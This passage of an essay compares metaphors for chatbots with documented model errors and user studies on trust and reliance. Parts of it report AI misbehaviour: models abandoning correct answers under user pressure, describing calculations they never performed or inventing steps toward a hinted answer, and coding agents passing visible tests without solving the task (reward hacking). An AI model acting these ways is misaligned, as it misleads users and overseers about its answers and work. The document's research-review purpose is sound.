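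A user who relies on testing also has to assume that tomorrow's photographs will resemble today's in whatever ways affect the model's accuracy. With a human meter reader, we know roughly what matters, such as poor light or a dirty dial. If the model were completely alien, we couldn't use its success on one set of photographs to predict how it would do on the next.

Models' errors are more regular than the word "alien" suggests. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive visual tasks by cause. When five or more models failed the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. On questions about whether something could be used or reached, the usual cause was misjudging size and fit. On questions about what would happen next, the most common cause was misjudging which way something was facing. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism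 in the age of Large Language Models*, argue for describing AI systems one capacity at a time, according to what each system has been shown to do. Even without the alien metaphor, a user who knows that a model often misjudges which way things face can check its reading of the arrow on a wiring diagram.

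## Five errors on which the metaphors disagree

People who picture a chatbot differently may still distrust many of the same answers, so the metaphors are easiest to tell apart on errors where their predictions differ. Researchers have documented five good examples. This section uses one fixed reading of each metaphor. The intern makes the mistakes of a bright, eager junior employee. Autocomplete writes whatever text is likely to come next. The role-player says what a helpful, knowledgeable assistant would say. The alien's failures don't match how hard people find a task.

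### Miscounting letters

Anyone who can spell "strawberry" can count its r's, so a user who pictures an intern or a knowledgeable assistant would not think to check a chatbot's count. A user who pictures an alien expects some easy tasks to go wrong but has no reason to suspect this one. A user who pictures autocomplete has no reason to suspect it either, unless they also know about tokens.

A model may receive "strawberry" as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry". Each token reaches the model as an entry in a fixed list, and nothing about the entry for "berry" shows that it contains two r's. The model has to learn that during training, and then add up the r's in all three pieces. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words, and it got 15.25% of them wrong. (People slip too: the article lists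 the pieces of "strawberry" as "str", "raw" and "berry", which contain four r's between them.)

Further training on examples of counting r's cut the model's error rate for that letter to 0.74%. The error rate for m's also fell, from 11.77% to 1.60%, but the rate for a's barely changed, from 12.98% to 12.62%. A child who has learned to count one letter can count any other, but the model seems to have learned partly how to count and partly which tokens contain an r.

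*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight fairly small open-weight models on a related task, giving the length of a word. Without written reasoning, the models answered correctly for 97.7% of English words that formed a single token, but only 46.2% of those that took six or more. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which makes counting harder for anyone.

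Comparing English with random strings of letters gives better evidence for the role of tokens. Across the benchmark's six tasks, the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference. Random strings break into smaller tokens, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English, so each token hides fewer letters. A user who knew only that autocomplete does best with familiar text would have predicted the opposite result.

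The simple version of this error has become rare in leading models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered two or three. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and reliably counted one. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that by November 2025 the most advanced chatbots could answer the strawberry question but still made mistakes on variants, such as "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r. Its evidence is a selection of screenshots, which can't establish an error rate, and the models are now a year old.

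### Inventing references

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) recounts that lawyers had to pay a $5,000 fine in 2023 for submitting legal research that cited cases a chatbot had invented. Three of the metaphors predict this error, and the alien metaphor makes no prediction. An intern may bluff, autocomplete can join likely names to likely titles, and a role-player acting as a scholar needs footnotes to fit the part.

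The autocomplete metaphor predicts these inventions in the most detail. They should combine familiar parts and be most common on subjects the training text barely covers. Studies reviewed in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found both patterns. Invented references often paired real authors with fictitious titles, and more than 80% of references were invented when the prompts concerned lower-income countries.

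Chatbots still invent references. A study of 42 topics, cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), found that in 2023 GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% of their references were invalid. Letting the models search online had no consistent effect. Even AI researchers miss some invented references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 of them in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

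Kalai and colleagues explain such inventions in two steps, the first of which concerns pretraining. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model straight from pretraining will invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. This assumes that the model's probabilities match the training text well overall, which pretraining encourages.

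The second step explains why post-training doesn't remove the problem. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability p of being right, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × penalty for a wrong answer

If a model's answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average when there is no penalty for wrong answers, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. With a one-point penalty, guessing loses 0.4 points on average. Nine of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers and the level of confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile.

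They compare the models to students who bluff in exams, which supports the intern metaphor. They also object to blaming autocomplete, because their argument would apply however a model produced its text, and people also speak one word at a time. But the first step of their argument depends on training a model to match a body of text, which is most of what the autocomplete metaphor describes. The second step proves that guessing raises a model's score under such scoring, but it doesn't show how many invented references the scoring causes.

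Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds a detail that none of the metaphors would suggest. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer by default, but recognising a name could switch that default off. The model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declined one about the unknown "Michael Batkin". It could invent an answer when it recognised a name but knew little else about the person. On this account, asking about an author the model barely knows is riskier than asking about one it doesn't know at all.

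### Giving way to an objection

Mollick advised users to point out a chatbot's mistakes as they would to a person. This works best if the chatbot can tell a justified objection from a mistaken one. The intern and role-player metaphors both predict that a chatbot will sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user objects, because the intern and the helpful assistant being played are both eager to please. An intern whose boss questions a correct total should instead check it again and then stand by it. The autocomplete metaphor could predict either giving in or arguing, since the people in the training text do both.

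*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models. More recent models do better. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same question changed 4% to 11% of answers, but that the models abandoned 13% to 27.5% of their correct answers when the user asserted something false.

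*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on trusses, the frameworks of bars that support bridges and roofs. Each model saw a student's correct solution and a message in which the student insisted it was wrong because friends, the professor and the answer key all had a different result. On problems the models had solved themselves, the best model rejected the correct work in 1.6% of cases and the worst in 50.0%. When students simply asked whether their work was correct, every model caught at least 90% of the planted errors. The researchers never asked that neutral question about correct work, so some of the rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault. The error has become rare in the leading models, at least on this task.

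How a model responds also depends on the form of the objection. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged answers from eleven models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and compared the results with those from the same conversations without the objection. On moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its answer 38 percentage points more often, but a mild challenge that stated no opinion added only 5 points. A model that keeps its answer after "are you sure?" may therefore still change it after "I think it's the other one".

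Huang and Zhang found that when users objected to arithmetic answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved like a good intern and Claude Haiku 4.5 like a bad one. Sonnet often redid the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies when there was no objection and in 70% to 91% after most of the civil objections, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku tended to give in without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Most of the models in the study ran without visible reasoning, so they may do better in products that use it.

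Whether an objection helps depends on how often the user is right to object. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two very small models on trivia questions. The objections turned about 42% of right answers into wrong ones and corrected only about 13% of wrong answers. If p is the share of the disputed answers that were right to begin with, then:

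average gain per objection = 0.13 × (1 − p) − 0.42 × p

The gain is positive only if p is below about 0.24, so with these models, more than three in four of a user's objections would have to be right for objecting to help. The threshold should be much less strict for a model that usually stands by its correct answers.

### Misreporting its own working

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. When asked how it got 95, it describes the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic's researchers traced the model's internal activity and found a different procedure. One path estimated the total while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and the model combined the two. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, but had to find its own way of doing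 the sums.

The role-player and autocomplete metaphors both predict this error. A character who is good at arithmetic would describe carrying the 1, and so would the most likely text. The alien metaphor correctly suggests an unusual method, but an alien might describe that method accurately. The intern metaphor gives the user reason to believe the chatbot's account of its method, as it does when the chatbot claims to have double-checked the figures.

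*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson on how people, too, often make up explanations of their own behaviour. A manager who knows that research might expect an intern to do the same, but most managers probably ask for an explanation because they expect to learn something from it.

The inaccurate account in the addition example did no harm, because the answer was right. Anthropic also asked the model for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily compute. The model's response described doing the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, inventing steps that led to the hinted answer. These are only a few examples from a small, now old model, and tracing even a short prompt took hours, so they don't show how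 often chatbots' accounts of their working are wrong.

Researchers have since examined whether models can observe their own processing at all. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input could predict labels derived from models' internal activity about as well as the models could. The models' success at this task had seemed to show that they could observe their own processing. In another test, four models often failed to distinguish direct tampering with their internal activity from a prompt that suggested the same idea. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for self-monitoring is insufficient, which doesn't rule it out. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that training can make self-descriptions more accurate, but recommends checking them by other methods when the stakes are high.

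### Passing the tests without solving the task

Programmers often check software with automated tests. A coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs with little supervision, can sometimes pass the tests with a program that doesn't do what the user wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. To detect it, they hide some tests from the agent.

*SpecBench* (2026) uses visible tests that try out each feature of a program separately and hidden tests that combine the same features, as a real user would. Its measure is:

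gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap remained. It was larger for smaller models and grew by 28 percentage points with every tenfold increase in code size. SpecBench counts the whole gap as reward hacking, but part of it may come from ordinary mistakes, since features that work separately can fail together, and this can happen in more places in a large program. Either way, a user who sees only passing tests will trust the program too much.

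A user who pictures an eager intern or a helpful assistant would expect an honest attempt that might fail some tests. A manager who has watched employees chase targets might be more suspicious, but that suspicion comes from experience with incentives, not from the metaphor. The autocomplete metaphor would lead a user to expect plausible code that may or may not work, but not code tailored to the tests, unless the user also knows that developers use reinforcement learning to reward passing tests. The name of a similar benchmark, *EvilGenie* (2025), suggests a fifth metaphor, a genie who grants a wish exactly as worded, which fits this error better than the other four.

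### The predictions side by side

The table gives each metaphor's prediction under its fixed reading. An asterisk means someone had published the general idea behind the prediction before researchers documented the example.

| Error | Intern | Autocomplete | Role-player | Alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounts letters | Predicts its absence | Silent | Predicts its absence | Silent |
| Invents references | Predicts the error | Predicts the error* | Predicts the error | Silent |
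| Drops a right answer when the user objects | Predicts the error | Silent | Predicts the error | Silent |
| Misreports its working | Predicts its absence | Predicts the error | Predicts the error* | Silent |
| Passes tests without solving the task | Predicts its absence | Silent | Predicts its absence | Silent |

Both asterisks are generous. Bender and colleagues described fluent text produced without regard to meaning in 2021, before ChatGPT, but did not forecast invented references. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot plays a character when it talks about itself, two years before Anthropic traced the addition example, but they did not forecast errors in explaining arithmetic. The other correct predictions were read from the metaphors after the errors were known, which made them much easier to get right.

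The hardest cells to fill in were the intern's for objections and autocomplete's for letters and tests. Someone who imagines a confident intern instead of an eager one would expect the chatbot to defend its correct answers. Autocomplete would gain two correct predictions if people using the metaphor also knew about tokens and reinforcement learning, but those predictions would come from the extra facts rather than the metaphor.

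The table also favours pessimistic metaphors, because every row is an error that models make. Like coverage, it doesn't count the good answers each metaphor would lead a user to distrust. None of the predictions from the autocomplete metaphor is wrong in the table, but people who held that view also expected models to keep failing at simple sums.

### What to do with a doubtful answer

The metaphors also suggest different next steps. A user who sees the chatbot as an intern would ask it to explain, and one who sees it as autocomplete would rephrase the request. One who sees it as a role-player would start a new conversation if it had slipped into the wrong character, and one who sees it as an alien would check its answer against something outside the chat.

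Asking the model why it gave an answer is the weakest of these, because the explanation may have little to do with how it reached that answer. Asking it to work through the problem again is better. DeepSeek's reasoning model counted letters correctly by spelling out the word, and Sonnet 4.6 often corrected its arithmetic by redoing it. Written steps also give the user something to check, even if they don't match what happens inside the model.

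Rephrasing or repeating a question can expose a guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got dates in July, June and January. The disagreement was a useful warning, but choosing among the answers would not have helped, because his birthday is in the autumn.

A chatbot's second attempt at a question is more independent of its first in a new conversation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), models chose between two possible latitudes for a city and then chose again, usually after advice attributed to another model. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when it couldn't. It never changed its answer when it could see its first choice and received no advice. This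 supports starting a new conversation to get a second opinion, but the figures don't show whether the answers improved.

Checking answers outside the chat has the best support. A user can count the letters in a word, look up a reference, or run tests that the coding agent has not seen. Sharing the findings with the model can also help it. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), four small open-weight models corrected 54% to 64% of their errors on average when given a relevant reference note after a wrong answer. When the researchers presented the same note as the user's own opinion, the models corrected 40% to 56%. Pasting in a source is therefore better than paraphrasing it as an objection.

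Some models may ignore even good evidence. Ma and colleagues found that training models to resist unsupported objections often made them worse at using evidence. On one set of questions, a Llama model gave up right answers 33 percentage points less often after the training, but it also used evidence to correct wrong answers about 50 points less often. If a reliable source contradicts a chatbot that won't change its answer, the user should trust the source.

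## Experiments that change how the model is described

The predictions compared so far came from one fixed reading of each metaphor rather than from people applying it. Some researchers have described the same system differently to different people and compared what they did. If a description changes how much people like or trust the system, that alone does not show that it helps them predict its errors.

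### Human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, used school mathematics to measure human projection, the habit of judging what is hard for a chatbot by what is hard for people. They paid adults to solve 414 multiple-choice problems from an international test to find out how hard each one was for people. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

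ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the people. But it failed roughly one problem in five whether people found the problems easy or hard, and human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results. A user who checked its answers to the half that people found harder would have caught about half of its errors (a coverage of about 0.50 and an error ratio of about 0.22), no better than checking half the problems at random.

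Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 participants how likely ChatGPT was to have solved particular problems, and asked 222 others the same about a randomly chosen person. For each extra point of human difficulty, the expected chance of success fell by 0.65 percentage points for a person and 0.32 for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and about 65% on the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. They had to try each problem themselves before making a forecast, which may have made them think more about how hard it was.

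The slope for ChatGPT may be smaller because people thought it was better at mathematics than the average person, so it doesn't have to mean that they projected only half as much. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, expectations fell by 0.35 per point of difficulty, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

The paper describes projection with a simple formula:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

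Here λ is 0 for someone who ignores human difficulty and 1 for someone who relies on it completely. If 80% of people fail a problem and the AI fails it 20% of the time, someone with a λ of 0.5 treats its difficulty as 50%.

Projection also affects what people learn from a single answer, because they take it as evidence of general ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong mathematician solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, a weak one solves 90% and 10%, and both types are equally common. If a stranger fails an easy problem, the odds are 10 to 1 that the stranger is weak. If the stranger fails a hard problem instead, the odds are only about 2 to 1. Solving a hard problem makes the odds 6 to 1 that the stranger is strong, while solving an easy one is almost no evidence.

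People reasoned about ChatGPT this way too. By the study's estimates, seeing it solve a problem that 87% of people fail raised expectations about 13 points more than seeing it solve one that 7% fail. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered expectations about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one. Vafa and colleagues found a similar habit across many more subjects.

These inferences make sense for a person but were wrong for GPT-3.5 on these problems. How hard people find a problem can be a better guide to errors on other tasks, as it was with syllogisms. The mathematics results are dated because leading models now solve far harder problems, and repeating the test on them would produce few errors to predict.

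### Morgan and the black box

Someone who fully projects human patterns of ability onto an AI should end up using it for everything or for nothing. If the AI beats people on hard problems, they would infer that it has more ability overall and expect it to beat people on easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux reasoned that a less human-like AI would encourage less projection and so lead to fewer all-or-nothing decisions.

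To test this in August 2024, they put together a blue set of problems that people solved 78% of the time and a green set that people solved 23% of the time. The AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 choices, 30 for each colour. Each time they handed a problem to the AI or to a random person, then saw whether their pick had solved it. Finally they decided who should solve ten problems of each colour, for a larger reward. The success rates give the number of right answers to expect from each decision:

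| Final decision | Right answers expected out of 20 |
|---|---|
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for easy problems, people for hard ones | 8.9 |

Only the description of the AI varied. For 59 participants it was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and example answers that appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them. For the other 58 it was a "black box", and the instructions avoided any hint of a human being, even describing it in the passive voice.

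Of the people who worked with Morgan, 34% ended up delegating everything to the AI, and 55% made the best decision. Of those who worked with the black box, only 15% delegated everything (p = 0.016), and 73% made the best decision (p = 0.046). Nobody had taught the black-box group how the AI worked or where it failed.

The drop in over-adoption is the more reliable of the two results. An earlier, larger sample, with 150 people in the Morgan group and 159 in the black-box group, showed the same drop but no increase in best decisions. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample hadn't realised which colour was harder. When they judged each person's decisions by that person's own beliefs about difficulty, the black box did help. For the second sample, they labelled the blue problems as grade-school level and the green ones as high-school level, and best decisions increased. Their explanation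 is plausible, but they reached it after seeing the first results.

The black box may also have helped by lowering people's opinion of the AI. After the 60 choices, those who worked with Morgan estimated, on average, that it would solve 71% of the easy problems and that people would solve 72%. Those who worked with the black box estimated 61% and 69%, which made people the obvious choice. The AI's true figure was 66%, so the Morgan group was about five points too high and the black-box group about five points too low. The difference in over-adoption remained when the researchers allowed for people's initial beliefs. But they had chosen the success rates so that over-adoption would be the likely mistake. If the AI had beaten people on both sets, a low opinion of it could have led people to use it too little.

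There is better evidence that the description reduced projection itself. In the larger sample, people who were ten points more confident than others about Morgan on easy problems ended up 2.6 points more confident about it on hard ones. For the black box, the difference was 0.7 points, which chance could explain. People who saw the black box seem to have stopped treating success on easy problems as a sign of success on hard ones.

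Even so, the experiment does not show that they became better at anticipating the AI's errors. The AI failed a third of the problems in each set, so a problem's colour did not predict whether the AI would get it wrong. The people who chose best had noticed that a task can be easy for humans without being easier for the AI. They stopped using human difficulty to predict its errors, as defenders of the alien metaphor recommend, but did not find a better predictor. The gain was modest, since giving the AI every problem led to an average of 1.2 fewer right answers out of 20.

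The two descriptions also differed in several ways. The effect might come from removing the name, the logo or the typing, or from the phrase "black box", a warning that people can't see inside.

### Mistakes that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also looked for projection outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matched each question to the closest one in its files and displayed an answer a person had already checked. When it failed, it usually gave sound advice about something else. One parent who asked for the best car seat got advice on where in the car to install one, and another got advice on brands of baby food.

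Both answers are useless to someone shopping for a car seat, but a person could conceivably make the first mistake. The researchers had parents rate how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand each question the same way. They then found five pairs of real exchanges in which the two answers were about equally useless but one mistake was more reasonable.

In the experiment, 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to conceive saw three good answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones. Half of them saw useless answers that were more reasonable mistakes, and the other half saw less reasonable ones. The less reasonable mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more, and their trust in it by 75% more. Everyone was then offered a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to a list of parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen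 by 49% of the group that saw the more reasonable mistakes and 39% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about six) used it.

Whether the second group made a mistake is debatable. Dewey's matching system did not measure similarity the way people do, and most of its answers were very useful, so an answer about baby food was not a sign that the others were bad. But the parents had little way of knowing that. Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that projection is irrational, since relying on what we know about people may be reasonable when we know almost nothing about the machine.

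This experiment varied the chatbot's mistakes, not its description, so it doesn't show that another metaphor would have helped. It does suggest a drawback of the intern metaphor, which is that a user who judges a chatbot as a person may drop a good one after a single absurd answer. However, Dewey's errors came from searching through stock answers, while most current chatbots write their own answers.

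### Machine, tool or companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, compared descriptions closer to those chatbot users hear. They made three videos, each under five minutes, based on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. The machine video explained how a language model produces text, the tool video explained what such a model is good for, and the companion video presented it as a social partner with intentions. All three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short account of how models learn from data.

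In November 2024, 470 people watched one of the videos or none, then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, and the others gave 2.40. The machine and tool videos did not noticeably change the ratings.

The companion group trusted the models' answers less than the tool group did (4.31 against 4.77), contrary to what a critic of person framing would expect. The tool and machine videos also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted, although the study did not test whether they could.

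The second study, in August 2025, measured what people did. Some of its 604 participants watched a video and the others did not. All of them answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from "Theta", a fictitious chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues made half of the replies wrong and half self-contradictory, and combined these features evenly so that a self-contradictory reply was as likely to be right as any other. One such reply said that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving was banned there.

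People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video made no significant difference to this average, which ranged from 74% in the tool group to 77% in the companion group. People agreed with 62% of Theta's replies when it contradicted itself and 85% when it was consistent. The machine video widened this gap, to 57% and 87%.

The description did change people's behaviour (p = 0.012 for the overall interaction between video and consistency). Outside the laboratory this change might be useful, because a reply that contradicts itself must contain at least one false statement. But it did not help people identify wrong answers in this test. Flagging all four contradictory replies would have given a coverage of 0.50 and an error ratio of 1.0, the same ratio as for all eight replies. The machine group also relied on consistent replies at least as much as the other groups did,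 and half of those replies were wrong.

Across all the groups, participants agreed with 71% of Theta's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056), but it is no sign that they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall, they chose the right answer about 45% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. Chen and colleagues had picked questions that few people could answer, and suggest that some participants already believed the wrong answer.

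Briefly using Theta, an unreliable chatbot, also weakened some effects of the videos. In the tool and companion groups, people who had answered the eight questions rated language models lower on abilities such as reasoning and knowing things than people who had only watched the video.

### Explaining how a writing assistant works

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer explanation of the mechanism on 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools. All watched a video on how to use a writing assistant. For half of them, the video also explained how the assistant worked, including how a language model produces likely continuations of the text and how the software filters them. This version lasted almost nine minutes instead of four.

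Each participant then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Pressing a key brought up as many as five suggestions from a version of GPT-3.5. The researchers had the software insert a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions, expecting people who understood the assistant to catch more of the mistakes.

People who watched the longer video averaged about 2.4 right answers on three questions about the assistant's inner workings, compared with 1.2 for the group that had learned only how to use it. But their letters contained more errors, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly (t(46) = 2.32, p < 0.05). Of the suggestions they accepted, 22.6% contained a planted mistake, compared with 14.6% for the other group. Both groups did better than random picking, which would have given about 40%.

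Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system made people trust it too much. The group with the longer video rated the assistant as easier to use, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In interviews, people in both groups said they had noticed the mistakes, and many had chosen suggestions based on how well they fitted their own style. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for, accepted or edited suggestions. Raters also found both groups' letters equally relevant, clear and suitable in tone.

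The evidence that the explanation did harm is weak. The difference in the share of flawed suggestions could be due to chance (p = 0.084). The number of flawed suggestions accepted per word differed more clearly (p = 0.015), but the researchers ran that analysis to explain an unexpected result. Native English speakers made up 67% of the group with the shorter video and 42% of the other group. Neither difference was significant once the analysis adjusted for native language. Grammarly also counts the writers' own slips, which might be more common among people writing in a second language.

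A pilot with eight people had pointed the other way: 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who had learned how the assistant worked were flawed, compared with 22% for the rest. The main study does show that people can learn how a system works without becoming noticeably better at catching its mistakes.

### A toddler or a shrewd executive

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how metaphors affect people's opinion of an AI system. They had 260 people plan a holiday with what was supposedly an AI travel agent. The researchers described the agent using metaphors that suggested either little competence, such as a toddler, or a lot, such as a shrewd executive. A hidden person wrote the agent's replies without knowing which metaphor the participant had seen.

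The service was equally good in every condition, but people liked the agent better and were more willing to use it again when the metaphor led them to expect less competence. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to contrast, meaning that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. Expecting more warmth had the opposite effect, making people more willing to cooperate with the agent. In a separate study, people choosing which system to try preferred those described as more competent. Describing an agent as highly competent may therefore attract users but leave them disappointed.

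This offers some support for Mollick's original case for the intern metaphor, which suggests limited competence and a friendly manner. But Khadpe and colleagues measured what people thought of the agent and whether they wanted to use it, not whether they could tell when it would be wrong.

### Why the results differ

Describing the AI as a black box improved people's decisions, the machine video led them to rely more on some answers and less on others, and the lesson on the writing assistant had no visible benefit. The researchers changed different things, so these results are less contradictory than they look. The black-box description discouraged an assumption people would otherwise have made. The videos that explained a mechanism gave people new information, which could help only if it was relevant to the errors they faced.

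The errors also differed between the two studies. Someone who learns that a machine produces text piece by piece, without necessarily checking it against what came before, has reason to watch for contradictions, and Theta's replies contained them. The same person has little reason to expect bad grammar, because likely text is usually grammatical. In the writing study, the mistakes were added on purpose through a separate instruction, so even someone who understood perfectly how a language model normally works would not have predicted them. People told that the software filters its suggestions may even have assumed that it removed the bad ones. This explanation fits both results, though neither study tested it.

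The people choosing between a human and either Morgan or the black box also saw whether each choice had succeeded, and could tell from a colour which problems belonged together. The people using Theta had to judge each answer from its text, without this help. A description that leaves users with an open mind is more useful when they have plenty of evidence to learn from.

The studies also measured different things, and reliance is easy to mistake for prediction. Reliance is how often people act on a model's answers. To see whether they can pick out the errors, we need to compare two figures:

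discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right.

| What the user does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80 answers at random | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 0 points |
| Accepts 50 answers at random | 45 of 90 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 points |
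| Accepts 80 answers and spots every error | 80 of 90 (89%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 89 points |

A metaphor that turned the first user into the second would greatly reduce reliance and look like a success to anyone worried about overtrust, but the user would be no better at spotting errors. Turning the first user into the third would make the user much better at spotting errors without changing reliance. Chen and colleagues report that overall reliance hardly varied with the video, which could in principle have hidden a large improvement of this kind. There was no such improvement across the study as a whole, where discrimination was about −9 points.

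Errors were also unusually common in these experiments. Theta was wrong half the time, 40% of the writing assistant's suggestions contained mistakes, and Morgan failed a third of its problems. The best current chatbots make mistakes much less often on everyday questions, and a warning that keeps people alert through eight bad replies may stop working after hundreds of good ones.

None of these experiments compared the intern, autocomplete, role-player and alien metaphors with one another, but their methods could be combined to do so. When Dreyfuss and Raux asked people to forecast ChatGPT's performance on each problem, they gave everyone the same description of ChatGPT. When they varied the description, they asked only for forecasts about a whole set of problems. An experiment could teach each person one of the four metaphors, then ask them to forecast whether the chatbot will answer each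 question correctly. This would directly test whether any of the metaphors helps people predict errors.

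## Teaching specific failures instead of a metaphor

Someone who knows that a chatbot gets a third of fraction problems wrong can check those problems without picturing an intern, a parrot or an alien. Some researchers would therefore give users a list of known failures. Others, such as Mollick, recommend hours of trial and error. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest reports that describe a model's expected behaviour in plain language, because a benchmark score of 85% means little to most people. They hope such reports would correct the mistaken inferences that Vafa and colleagues documented.

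A general warning, such as the usual notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, is not enough. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in medical education in which such warnings failed. In the experiments described in TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, people sorted geometric shapes with advice from an AI system that the researchers made steadily worse. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it.

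More specific lessons look more promising. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues used a short animation or a set of images to teach Australian adults which health questions are risky to ask ChatGPT. Among the 592 people analysed, the lessons reduced intentions to ask the riskier questions but not the safer ones. However, a question can be risky because a wrong answer would do harm, even if ChatGPT usually answers it correctly.

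### Turning wrong answers into lessons

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, devised a way to produce such lessons automatically. Stringham and colleagues describe the method as four stages:

1. Choose a model and a set of questions, and separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. Have a program find what the wrong ones have in common and describe it in words.
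3. Turn each description into a rule, such as not using the model for linear equations, and teach people the rules with practice questions.
4. Test whether the lesson helped.

Mozannar and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar examples and looks for groups where people should rely on the AI more or less than they do. A language model describes each group, and the program looks for examples that the description wrongly includes or leaves out. In one case, the language model first described a group as highways at night. After the program found a similar picture of a busy city street, the language model narrowed the description to uncongested highways.

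In their first test, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition system. Those who had taken the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who had not (p = 0.042). Another group practised on examples with feedback but received no descriptions. They were right 80.4% of the time, too close to the other two results to show how much the descriptions added to the practice.

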